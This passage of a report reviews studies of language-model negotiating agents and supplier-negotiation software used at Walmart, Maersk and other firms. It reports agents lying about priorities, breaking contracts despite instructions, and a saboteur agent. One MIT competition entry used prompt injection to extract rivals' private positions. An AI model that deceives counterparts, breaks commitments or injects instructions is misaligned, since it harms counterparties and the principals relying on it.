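Sarker and colleagues chose these two models partly because others had little room to improve: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version of GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of the main negotiations without trust scores. A saboteur that blocks deals also leaves much more evidence than a partner who overstates what early payment is worth, so an agent that counts only visible misconduct could give a skilful liar a perfect score.

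### Who keeps the promise

A reputation deters lying only if the liar cannot shed it. A firm that has traded under one name for 30 years has a lot to lose, but someone can set up a new agent under a new name in minutes. Suppose every lie comes to light, but half of the exposed liars return under a new name that nobody recognises. This has the same effect as discovering only half of all lies, and it raises the threshold in the yearly contract from 0.25 to 0.40. Partners can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers or charging them an entry fee, but both measures also penalise honest newcomers.

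A relationship also depends on memory. A TASMAN agent can enter a negotiation with a trust score of 0.8 for a supplier but no record that it owes the supplier a favour. This is a design choice, since an agent could easily store every message and delivery date, search them in seconds, and pass them all to its successor. A human buyer who changes jobs takes most of that knowledge with them. But an agent with a complete archive still has to use it well, which the TASMAN agents failed to do.

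A partner who has learned to rely on a firm's agent may also know little about how it will behave after the firm replaces the underlying model. As suppliers carrying out catering contracts, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke faith with its honest counterpart in 16 per cent of games and Claude Opus 5 did so in 42 per cent. A short instruction changed the models' behaviour even more than the choice of model did. Firms replace their human buyers too, but partners can usually see that a new person has taken over, and that person has a career to protect.

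The firm can supply much of what the agent lacks. It keeps its name when it changes models, it can lose customers, and a court can order it to pay damages. If it treats whatever its agent says as its own word, the supplier can trust the firm without having to trust the model. This works less well for informal promises, because an agent might tell a supplier "we'll make it up to you next quarter" without anyone at the firm knowing. Unless someone decides who has to honour that promise, the supplier has done a favour for an agent that may no longer exist when it is time to return it.

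Software may also be able to make commitments that people can't. Sajja and colleagues show that if an agent can bind itself to a plan, keeping a contract can be rational even in a single deal, because others will then be willing to sign with it. A person can only promise to stick to a plan, but a firm could let a neutral party confirm that the program releasing its payments will pay on delivery. An instruction to a language model offers less assurance, since some agents in the catering study broke their contracts even after being told not to.

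Some of this needs shared infrastructure. In Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), the director of the Scaling Trust programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, discusses the research and infrastructure that agents would need to deal with each other securely, even when their interests differ. Sajja and colleagues also point to research on contracts written as programs that carry out the terms automatically, and on contracts with penalties for breach.

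Such contracts work best for promises a machine can check. A program can release a payment when a warehouse scans a delivery, but it would struggle to judge whether a supplier did its best in an emergency. The penalty for lying about priorities has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of discovery. If a lie gains the buyer 10 points and is discovered one time in ten, deterring it requires a deposit of at least 100 points, which is more than the 80 points an honest deal is worth to the buyer.

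## How language-model agents perform when there is value to create

An agent that keeps every promise can still agree to a deal that is worse for both sides than another available deal. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving language models complete scoring tables, letting them negotiate, and comparing each deal with the alternatives. Because each agent knows exactly what its principal wants, a bad result can't be due to poor instructions.

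### Easy agreement, poor deals

For *Mind or Message?* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues built 40 scenarios with value to create, some about a job offer and others about a supplier contract. Each had five issues with five options per issue, which makes 3,125 possible packages. The two sides gave different weights to two of the issues, so they could logroll. A third issue was purely distributive, a fourth was compatible, and a fifth hardly mattered to either side. Each side's reservation value was 30 per cent of its maximum score.

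Agents from two model families played every scenario four times. They took each role twice, once under instructions to describe their priorities truthfully and once with permission to misrepresent them.

The agents agreed in 154 of the 160 negotiations (96.2 per cent), after an average of about six turns. Only one of those deals (0.7 per cent) was on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. In 118 deals (76.6 per cent), the agents did not choose the option that both sides liked best on the compatible issue.

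Li and colleagues compared these results with what the agents would have got from a package drawn at random from all those that both sides would accept:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option chosen on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value, and the other two differences from chance are not statistically significant. The frontier figure looks worse than it is because only about one in 90 acceptable packages lies on the frontier, compared with half in the delivery and payment example. The result on the compatible issue is harder to excuse because the agents only had to notice that they wanted the same thing.

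The loss of joint value, however, is probably worse than it looks, because joint value seems to include the points each side could have had without a deal. In the delivery and payment example, the middle package is worth 100 of a possible 160 points, a loss of 37.5 per cent. But the two sides' BATNAs are worth 70 points together, so the middle package gains them only 30 of a possible 90 points, a loss of 67 per cent. If the best package in one of Li and colleagues' scenarios were worth 140 points, a deal that fell 20.5 per cent short of it would lose about 36 per cent of the possible gain.

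Deception doesn't explain much of the lost value. Agents lost 19.5 per cent of the joint value when they were told to be truthful and 21.6 per cent when they could mislead each other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the agents told to be truthful mostly failed to find the equivalent of the 80-point deal that two honest parties find in the negotiator's dilemma.

### Reading the other side's priorities

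One possible reason is that the agents misjudged what the other side wanted. Li and colleagues checked this by giving a model the finished transcript and asking it to describe the other side's preferences. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five issues. It identified the compatible issue 36.9 per cent of the time, and its estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

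To find out where the mistakes came from, the researchers gave the same transcripts to a model playing an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind. The outsider's scoring table used the same weights as the negotiator it had to describe in one version, and reversed weights in the other. The transcripts were identical in both versions, so a model relying only on them should have given the same answer each time.

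The model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its own table matched the negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when its table was reversed. It evidently filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences, much as people with fixed-pie bias do. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it.

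The seniority label did affect one answer, raising the model's estimate of the negotiator's reservation value by 1.10 points and its average error by 1.09. The error could rise almost as much as the estimate only if nearly all the estimates were already too high. An agent that overestimates what the other side needs may give away more than it has to, or conclude that no deal is possible.

These results come from one model, which answered all 2,880 questions. Li and colleagues don't name the two families that negotiated. They also found only a weak link between reading the other side accurately and reaching a good deal. Pairs with more accurate estimates lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, compared with 21.3 per cent for less accurate pairs. But the more accurate pairs settled the compatible issue well more often, in 26.7 per cent of deals compared with 18.8 per cent.

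### Knowing the priorities and not using them

A more direct test is to tell the agents what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, did this with agents negotiating ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the buyer's agent, the seller's agent or both received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

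The information helped surprisingly little. Each side could score at most 1, and the two scores added up to 1.096 when neither agent had the list and 1.148 when both did, an increase of less than 5 per cent. When only the seller's agent had the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But they often gave the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return on their own priorities. The final price also depended much more on the first price proposed than on the agents' preferences. Similarly, the honest TASMAN agents identified the saboteur but did not use that knowledge well.

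Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming one term to concede and one to demand. This made individual offers look more like logrolling, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A good package may depend on several exchanges that are worthwhile only in combination, and a template for one exchange at a time doesn't help an agent plan those.

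The design may have encouraged the agents to give in. Each side's reservation value was its score for the worst possible contract, so almost any deal was acceptable and the agents had little reason to hold out for more. A version with reservation values high enough to rule out an easy compromise would show whether the agents start using what they know.

### When money can even things out

Agents should find it easier to create value when one side can compensate the other in money. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested this in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) using AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents saw pictures and descriptions of the product, then negotiated the price along with other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length.

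Each term had a monetary value that did not depend on the other terms. The best approach is therefore to choose the terms other than price that create the most total value, then use the price to divide the gain. Suppose each day of faster delivery is worth $6 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, and the seller could deliver up to four days sooner. Delivering four days sooner creates $16. If the two sides compromise on two days, they create only $8, and changing the price cannot recover the other $8.

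Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B. The agents typically finished in three to seven of the 20 rounds allowed, and ran out of time in 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. But their deals captured on average only 57 per cent (InternVL3) to 67 per cent (Gemini) of the largest possible gain.

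Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 per cent of the maximum in 21.2 per cent of its deals, more often than any other model, but many of those deals were lopsided. At most 8.9 per cent of any model's deals were both close to the maximum and fair. The fairness test was lenient, since it allowed a split of up to about 72 to 28 when the deal captured the whole gain.

These losses could have causes other than missed trades. Liu and colleagues told the agents to keep their preferences confidential, so an agent that said "delivery matters most to me" would have disobeyed its instructions. Three-quarters of the tasks also had more than one buyer or seller. In those tasks, the maximum was the gain from the best possible pairing, so agents could lose value by choosing the wrong partner as well as by agreeing on the wrong terms.

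AgenticPay's headline score is a poor measure of value creation because it also rewards equal splits. A deal that captured all the value but gave one side 90 per cent of it would score only about 49 out of 100. Gemini's score of 42.3, the highest, therefore doesn't mean that it captured 42 per cent of the value.

### Agents compared with business students

People also leave a lot of joint value unclaimed, so it matters how agents compare with them. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on exercises from MBA negotiation courses. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate had six rounds to settle several terms of a job offer. Each knew its own payoff for every outcome and its own BATNA. Twenty-three pairs of business students played the exercise, and each of 13 language models played it 20 times against a copy of itself.

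The researchers also ran the models with what they call a harness, which adds two steps before each message. The model first updates its notes on the negotiation and on what the other side seems to want, then sets goals and tactics for the round. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain over the two BATNAs that some of the pairs captured.

| Pair | Without the harness | With the harness |
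|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| **Business students** | **87.4%** | n/a |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, while ERNIE-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students.

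This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't make integrative deals. The students were at the end of a negotiation course, which makes them a harder test than the general public, although there were only 23 pairs, all from one university. The models also had an advantage, because the researchers selected the 13 finalists from 326 models for their ability to reliably complete this same exercise.

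Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gain and the students 39.7. In another job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent even with the harness and the students 53.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-5 therefore had a clear advantage only in bargaining over price, as expected if the claim about software is right. But the students had received coaching on integrative negotiation just before the job exercise, which may explain some of the change. The percentages measure only how the two sides divided the gain, so they don't show whether a person and an agent create as much value together as two people do.

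*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built Bayesian programs in the same multiplayer bargaining game. People and language models got similar results overall. The Bayesian programs gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

Agents also lied less when there was more than price to discuss. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated how often each model lied, using language models as judges and checking them against human ratings. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was 46.8 per cent in a price negotiation and 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 50.4 and 23.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that arguments about price depend more on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival offers. But false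 claims about priorities are also hard to check, so judges that read only what the agents wrote may have missed some.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports a December announcement of a Yale study that may be related to PieArena, since most of the PieArena team works at Yale. The study covers 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, while PieArena has more than 25,000 transcripts and 13 models. Because these figures differ and the announcement names neither the models nor the winner, it is unclear whether the study uses PieArena's data.

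### Whether warmth pays

Good relationships help people negotiate, and a principal might hope to get the same benefit by telling an agent to be friendly. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition that bears on this. Entrants wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other in a round-robin tournament. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the entrants came from more than 40 countries, and the exercises ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Liang and Xu give the totals as 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations.

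*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, found that principles from human negotiation still applied to language-model agents. Warm agents reached more deals and therefore created more value, but they claimed less in each deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Some entrants also tried to get other agents to reveal private information. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

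An agent can claim less per deal and still earn more in total if it closes more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 95 of 100 negotiations and gets 48 points from each, while a cold one closes 75 and gets 55 from each. The warm agent would earn 4,560 points and the cold one 4,125.

That advantage may not last, because the agents in the early version ran on GPT-4o-mini, which missed far more deals than newer models in the single-price tests of Zhang and colleagues. An agent that already reaches agreement 96 per cent of the time would gain few deals by being warmer, but it could still lose value in each one. Repeating the competition with current models would show whether warmth is still an advantage.

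The results also don't show that warmth helps agents find better trades. Warm agents could create more value just by avoiding breakdowns, without noticing that one side cares about delivery and the other about payment.

PieArena suggests that being well liked slightly reduces an agent's share of the gain. An agent whose reputation was one standard deviation better than its opponent's got a share about 1.8 percentage points smaller, while one that lied more than its opponent by one standard deviation got a share about 1.9 points larger. These were single negotiations between agents with no later deals to protect, so the figures don't measure what an agent could gain over time from a reputation for honesty.

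### Why agents stop short

Poor understanding of the other side is part of the explanation. In AgenticPay, agents wrote an estimate of the other side's limit and tactics before each message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in negotiations with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. PieArena's harness includes a similar step and helped weaker models a lot. But the car-sale agents had an accurate list of the other side's priorities and still made little use of it, so better information alone is not enough.

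The harness may have helped because it prompted the model to plan the whole round, while the car-sale template, which did not help, required only one concession and one demand. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show which kind of planning works.

The agents may also settle too soon. The two weakest models in AgenticPay were the quickest, averaging 3.2 rounds. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models took 3.25 rounds and captured more of the value than the weakest, which took 2.75. The older trade-off programs of Faratin and colleagues needed 14 to 19 rounds to do much better than splitting every issue evenly.

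GPT-5 captured 96 per cent of the possible gain in PieArena within a limit of six rounds. Programs that exchange only offers need many rounds because each offer reveals little. An agent that can ask "which matters more to you, the salary or the start date?" may need only one or two. How an agent uses its rounds therefore seems to matter more than how many it uses. An agent that accepts the first package above its reservation value will miss most of the gain however many rounds it has.

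A habit of agreeing could explain why agents accept such packages. Developers train language models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, and a negotiating agent may extend some of that helpfulness to the other side. This explanation fits the car experiment, in which the seller's agents became more accommodating when they learned what the buyer wanted. Liang and Xu also cite a 2026 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models were more inclined than people to reach agreement. There, however, this tendency made the results more efficient, so it doesn't always waste value.

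Many agents lied in PieArena, and many of Claude's best deals in AgenticPay heavily favoured one side, so agents are not simply too nice. A polite, accommodating agent may still not look for a package that would suit both sides better.

An agent can also be agreeable without trusting the other party. In another experiment that Liang and Xu cite, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) had language models choose a contract to motivate someone whose effort the models couldn't observe. The models preferred enforceable incentives, while people often chose bonuses that depended on trust. If this holds more widely, agents may readily accept proposals but avoid the informal promises that long business relationships rely on.

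Limited ability probably explains much of the rest, because an agent that can't work out what a package is worth will struggle to compare packages. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right 5.4 per cent of the time and captured 80.5 per cent of the possible gain, while GPT-5 got them right 99.6 per cent of the time and captured 96.0 per cent.

Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Without the harness, Grok-3's calculations were right only 15.3 per cent of the time, but it captured more of the gain than Claude Opus 4.5. With the harness, it nearly matched GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations became less accurate with the harness, perhaps because the extra notes gave it more to keep track of. A separate program could do these calculations reliably and leave the conversation to the model.

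Skill at bargaining over price does not reliably predict skill at creating value either. Claude Opus 4.6 won the largest share of the zone of possible agreement in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, created less value than the business students in PieArena. Some of this difference may reflect improvements between the two versions. The tests also used different kinds of counterpart. When two models negotiate, either could be responsible for a bad deal. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using a programmed counterpart, but they tested only price.

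### What stronger models have fixed

Stronger models now rarely accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only weak models still accepted many loss-making contracts. In PieArena, nine of the 13 models respected their BATNAs at least 99 per cent of the time, and the worst, ERNIE-4.5, did so 95 per cent of the time.

Strong models can also resist some attempts to exploit them. In a small test, Liu and colleagues had a programmed buyer offer the full asking price while slipping an extreme clause into the contract, such as a right to refunds for 100 years. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently noticed and refused such clauses. The test would be harder if the buyer adapted its wording after each refusal.

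Progress on joint value has been less even. GPT-5 came close to the maximum in PieArena, but the later GPT-5.4 fell well short of it in AgenticPay. AgenticPay's agents were told to keep their preferences secret, had to interpret pictures, and often had several possible partners, so the lower result doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse. The comparison suggests that a model's success in a simple classroom exercise may not carry over to a more complicated market.

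Most of these results also come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Besides the MIT competition, the car-sale experiment and most of PieArena used models from 2025. AgenticPay is more recent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Li and colleagues don't say which models they used, so it is hardest to tell how current their results are.

Some problems remain even with newer models. Sajja and colleagues' catering agents ran on more recent models than AgenticPay's but still struggled to write good contracts under uncertainty. In Anthropic's book market, the main handicap was poor briefing. Models seem to be improving fastest where someone has written down all the options and their exact values, which is also where an ordinary program does best.

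A principal may find it hard to tell whether its own agent has this problem. Li and colleagues note that neither the transcript nor a satisfaction survey would reveal the lost value, because the conversation is polite and the agents reach a deal that is better than none. The principal can't calculate the loss from its own scoring table alone, because it would also need the other side's. But it can test the agent beforehand in invented negotiations where it knows both tables, and compare the agent's deals with the best packages available.

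## Supplier negotiations that companies already automate

Companies already automate some supplier negotiations, without waiting for agents that reach the Pareto frontier. Since 2021, the retailer Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with suppliers that its buyers had no time for. The software comes from Pactum, a Californian start-up with Estonian founders. Remko Van Hoek of the University of Arkansas and his co-authors described the first trial in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022.

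### Walmart's trial in Canada

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to *Chatbot Negotiations*, a summary from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, about a fifth of Walmart's supplier agreements were standard forms that nobody had negotiated. Hiring buyers to negotiate them would have cost more than the better terms were worth.

The trial lasted three months and covered 89 suppliers of things that Walmart's stores use, such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment terms and lower prices. In return, the chatbot could soften the standard clause on Walmart's right to terminate the contract, or offer the supplier a chance to sell more.

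Walmart's buyers prepared the chatbot by describing scenarios, which became scripts for the conversation. In *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, Kahn (2021) reports that Pactum's staff usually set up the software by asking the client what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which trade-offs it will make, and which limits the software must never cross.

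In a chat window, a chatbot asks the supplier to choose between alternatives, and sometimes repeats back what the supplier has just written so that the supplier feels listened to. The software then looks for the package worth most to the client that the supplier should still find satisfactory.

In the Canadian trial, 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers agreed to a deal, after an average of 11 days. Van Hoek and his co-authors put Walmart's average saving at 1.5 per cent. Walmart then extended the programme to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and by late 2022 the agreement rate had risen to 68 per cent and the average saving to 3 per cent. The later agreement rate comes from a Walmart executive, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3 per cent figure to Pactum. If the savings are measured against terms that nobody had negotiated,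 they don't show that the chatbot bargains better than a human buyer.

In interviews after the trial, 83 per cent of the suppliers that had closed deals spoke favourably about the chatbot, and they particularly liked being able to answer at their own pace. That percentage excludes suppliers that did not close a deal. Even if the interviewers reached all 57 that did, only about 47 suppliers spoke favourably, or just over half of those approached.

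Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reports that three-quarters of suppliers later told Walmart they would rather negotiate with its chatbot than with a person. An interview with Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) puts the figure at 80 per cent. Some of these suppliers may never have had a real negotiation with a Walmart buyer to compare it with, and a small supplier has reason to be polite to a large customer. Walmart's Darren Carithers compared the chatbot to self-checkout, which some shoppers love and others avoid because they want to see a person.

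### What the software traded

These negotiations are partly integrative because the software trades concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $10,000 of shopping carts a month. If Walmart starts paying a month later, it holds an extra $10,000, which is worth $500 a year at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The supplier is smaller and borrows at 10 per cent, so the delay costs it $1,000 a year.

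In return, Walmart promises to give notice before it ends the contract. The promise costs Walmart $100 a year in lost flexibility and is worth $1,500 to the supplier, which can plan its production. The table compares this package with one in which Walmart gets a discount instead of later payment.

| Package | Walmart's gain | Supplier's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and later payment | $400 | $500 | $900 |
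| Notice and a $700 discount | $600 | $800 | $1,400 |

Both packages are better than the standard contract for both sides. The second is better for both than the first, because later payment costs the supplier more than Walmart gains from it. A program instructed to get later payment could stop at the first package and record a success, much as the language-model agents settled for merely acceptable deals. Walmart's saving would not show that $500 had been missed.

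The shipping company Maersk has used Pactum's software to agree on routes with local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship arrives, Mahoney reports in *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*. The truckers get guaranteed work, and Maersk avoids a last-minute search for truckers.

Binmore and Vulkan recommended auctions for a buyer with many possible suppliers. Maersk already used them, but its head of digital procurement, Jacob Gorm Larsen, told Kahn that an auction on price alone reveals little about delivery times and payment terms. It can also drive away suppliers that charge more but offer better service. Larsen hoped that a chatbot's questions would show more clearly what each side would trade.

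### What people had already done

In the shopping-cart example, people have to supply Walmart's software with two figures, the $500 that a month's delay is worth to Walmart and the $100 that the notice clause costs it. Before the chatbot sends its first message, the client's staff and Pactum's experts work together to list the issues, decide how much of one to give up for another, and set the limits. This is the preference elicitation that agents struggled with in Anthropic's book market.

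The supplier's side needs no elicitation in advance because a person who knows the business answers for the supplier and can refuse a bad package. Walmart's trial therefore automated only one side of the negotiation. Rand, Pactum's chief executive, told Mahoney that large trucking companies had asked for a bot on their side too. The truckers would then have to brief their own bots as carefully as Maersk briefs Pactum's.

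Walmart had also chosen supplier relationships in which a failed negotiation would do little harm. If talks over shopping carts fail, stores still have goods to sell, and the existing contract presumably continues. These relationships are very different from relational contracts, which firms keep because they value future business.

Once the figures are set, the software can use a wrong one thousands of times. Liang and Xu point out that delegating to agents allows systematic errors, as well as gains, to spread across transactions. If the notice clause really cost Walmart $700 a year instead of $100, the first package would lose it $200 a year. Pactum has said that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time. The same mistake in 2,000 contracts would cost Walmart $400,000 a year, even though every contract would count as an agreement.

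### How far the practice has spread by 2026

Other large companies now use such software, with varying degrees of human control. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) distinguish three kinds of system: those that only advise, those that negotiate within limits while people make the critical decisions, and those that close deals alone. The table lists their examples and the manufacturer Honeywell, which appears in Pactum's *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work*.

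| Company | What the software negotiates | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items | None |
| Maersk | Freight services | A person approves the final agreement |
| Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom | Maintenance and operations contracts | People make the critical decisions |
| Honeywell | Payment terms, rebates and discounts | None in at least some deals |

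The Walmart entry covers more than the equipment in the Canadian trial. The contracts at Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom probably matter more to those companies than shopping carts do to Walmart, and people there still make the important decisions.

Vendors sometimes describe their customers' automation as more advanced than the customers do. Pactum presents the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize USA as already running its supplier negotiations autonomously. But Sean Sieper, a director at the group, says it has "begun piloting" the software with select suppliers and calls this an early step.

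Deals have grown but are still small for the companies involved. Pactum reports that Honeywell's negotiations, more than 2,500 of them, have covered over $500 million of spending, or about $200,000 each. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for buying software, reports a similar total for more than 4,000 negotiations, or about $125,000 each. These are vendors' figures, and the averages could reflect a few large contracts and many small ones.

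Language models have made the conversation more flexible, but the range of terms is still narrow. Procurement Magazine's *How Pactum AI Is Rewiring Procurement Negotiations* (2025) describes software that reads a purchase request, determines whether it is negotiable, and opens a text chat with the supplier to trade terms such as price and payment. Human Progress notes that Pactum's language models analyse the current request and similar earlier ones but don't generate new clauses, so they would not propose a new term that meets both sides' needs.

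Fixed limits also protect the client from manipulation. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, one successful entry in the MIT competition used prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions) to trick opposing agents into revealing their private positions. A separate program can stop a manipulated agent from accepting a bad price, but the supplier can still use any limit the agent has already revealed.

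### What happens to the relationship

*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments by independent researchers on how suppliers respond to a chatbot buyer, which was based on ChatGPT. Business students played the suppliers in two experiments, and professional negotiators played them in the other.

When the chatbot bargained competitively, it got a bigger discount and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the result and were more eager to deal with it again. They also matched the competitive chatbot's language more closely, becoming more insistent and intimidating.

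A company that judges its software by savings will therefore tend to choose the competitive version. This may lead to worse results in later negotiations, since people who felt better after one negotiation got better joint results in the next. Herold and colleagues measured whether suppliers wanted to deal again, but not whether real suppliers came back or what they charged.

Li's *AI and Procurement* describes a field experiment in which a trading company asked suppliers on an online platform for wholesale quotes. Suppliers quoted higher prices to chatbots than to human buyers, but the chatbots got lower quotes when they signalled that a smart system would help choose the supplier. Perhaps suppliers expected a simple chatbot to accept an inflated price and a smarter one to compare offers.

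These suppliers were only quoting a price, so the experiment doesn't show how years of automated contracts affect a relationship. A teaching case about Pactum from the business school Thunderbird mentions the difficulty of maintaining supplier relationships and balancing automation with personal contact. But suppliers that had only received a standard form have little personal contact to lose, and some small suppliers told Pactum that they felt more "heard" by the chatbot than they ever had by the company.

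### Why companies delegate small deals

*The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, published by the business school INSEAD in INSEAD Knowledge, argues that companies automate only repetitive, low-value negotiations with few issues. Deals of $200,000 are hard to call low-value, and the maintenance contracts at Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom are a partial exception. The rest of the claim has held up better, since Honeywell's three issues are all about money and the largest users still repeat the same kind of negotiation. Even Pactum concedes in Procurement Magazine that strategic suppliers and major contracts need human judgement.

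INSEAD gives two reasons for the limit. Companies want to contain the losses from software errors, and software can't do some parts of complex negotiations, such as building trust. If companies are just being cautious, they will delegate larger deals as they gain experience with small ones, but that experience won't be enough if the software lacks a necessary ability.

The cost of a buyer's time is another, simpler reason. Suppose a human buyer spends $5,000 of working time on a negotiation and improves the terms by 3 per cent. On a $50,000 contract the gain is $1,500, so the company won't assign a buyer. On a $100 million contract the gain is $3 million. An agent that got 2.9 per cent on the large contract would save $5,000 in wages but get terms worth $100,000 less. The company should therefore automate the small deal and keep the buyer on the large one, even if the agent is nearly as good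 and the supplier doesn't mind dealing with it.

Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, made much the same argument in an October 2026 podcast. *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese report on the conversation by 鲍 (Bao), quotes him as saying that large companies did not care about purchases below $50,000 before they had agents. An imperfect agent carries almost no risk on these purchases, because otherwise no one would negotiate them.

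Keil's account also supports the view that companies limit automation out of caution. Keil says no customer lets Lio's agents negotiate alone at first, because customers trust neither the company nor the technology. The agent drafts each move and a person approves it, starting with deals of $10,000 or $20,000. As customers gain confidence, they let the agent negotiate alone over tens and then hundreds of thousands of dollars. Keil is selling the product, but the software's abilities alone can't easily explain why the limit rises with customers' confidence.

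Herold and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared non-critical items with bottleneck items, which are hard to obtain elsewhere, and found no significant evidence that the type of item mattered. But participants only read that an item was hard to replace, whereas a real supplier's factory may depend on the contract. The result suggests that an item's importance alone doesn't stop a chatbot from negotiating successfully, but we can infer little from it about contracts with terms that nobody can define in advance.

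For those contracts, the explanation based on ability is stronger. In long-term supply deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Lio keeps professional engineers involved and has its software advise them. If a supplier asks for 10 per cent more because oil has risen by 10 per cent, the software shows that oil-based materials make up only 30 per cent of the part, so the higher oil price justifies an increase of only about 3 per cent. This is a useful check on a distributive claim, but the engineers still have to decide whether a different part would suit both companies better.

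INSEAD's article notes that negotiators sometimes disclose confidential details informally to build trust or get past a deadlock. An automated negotiation records everything, so the supplier may worry that the customer will use the information later. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. A supplier that notices this has a reason to disclose less next time. A more eloquent agent wouldn't solve this problem, but a binding limit on how the customer uses the record might.

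Software that bargains well can also do a company serious damage. PYMNTS describes a hypothetical scenario from a World Economic Forum article in which an agent renegotiates contracts so successfully that a critical supplier collapses. The risk follows from how companies instruct these systems. If nobody has assigned a value to the supplier's survival, the agent will treat each extra discount as pure gain.

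Companies that require human approval could test which explanation is right by recording how often their staff reject or rewrite an agent's deals, and why. If staff approve nearly every large deal unchanged, caution is probably the main limit. If they keep adding terms that nobody had listed for the agent, the problem is what the software can do.
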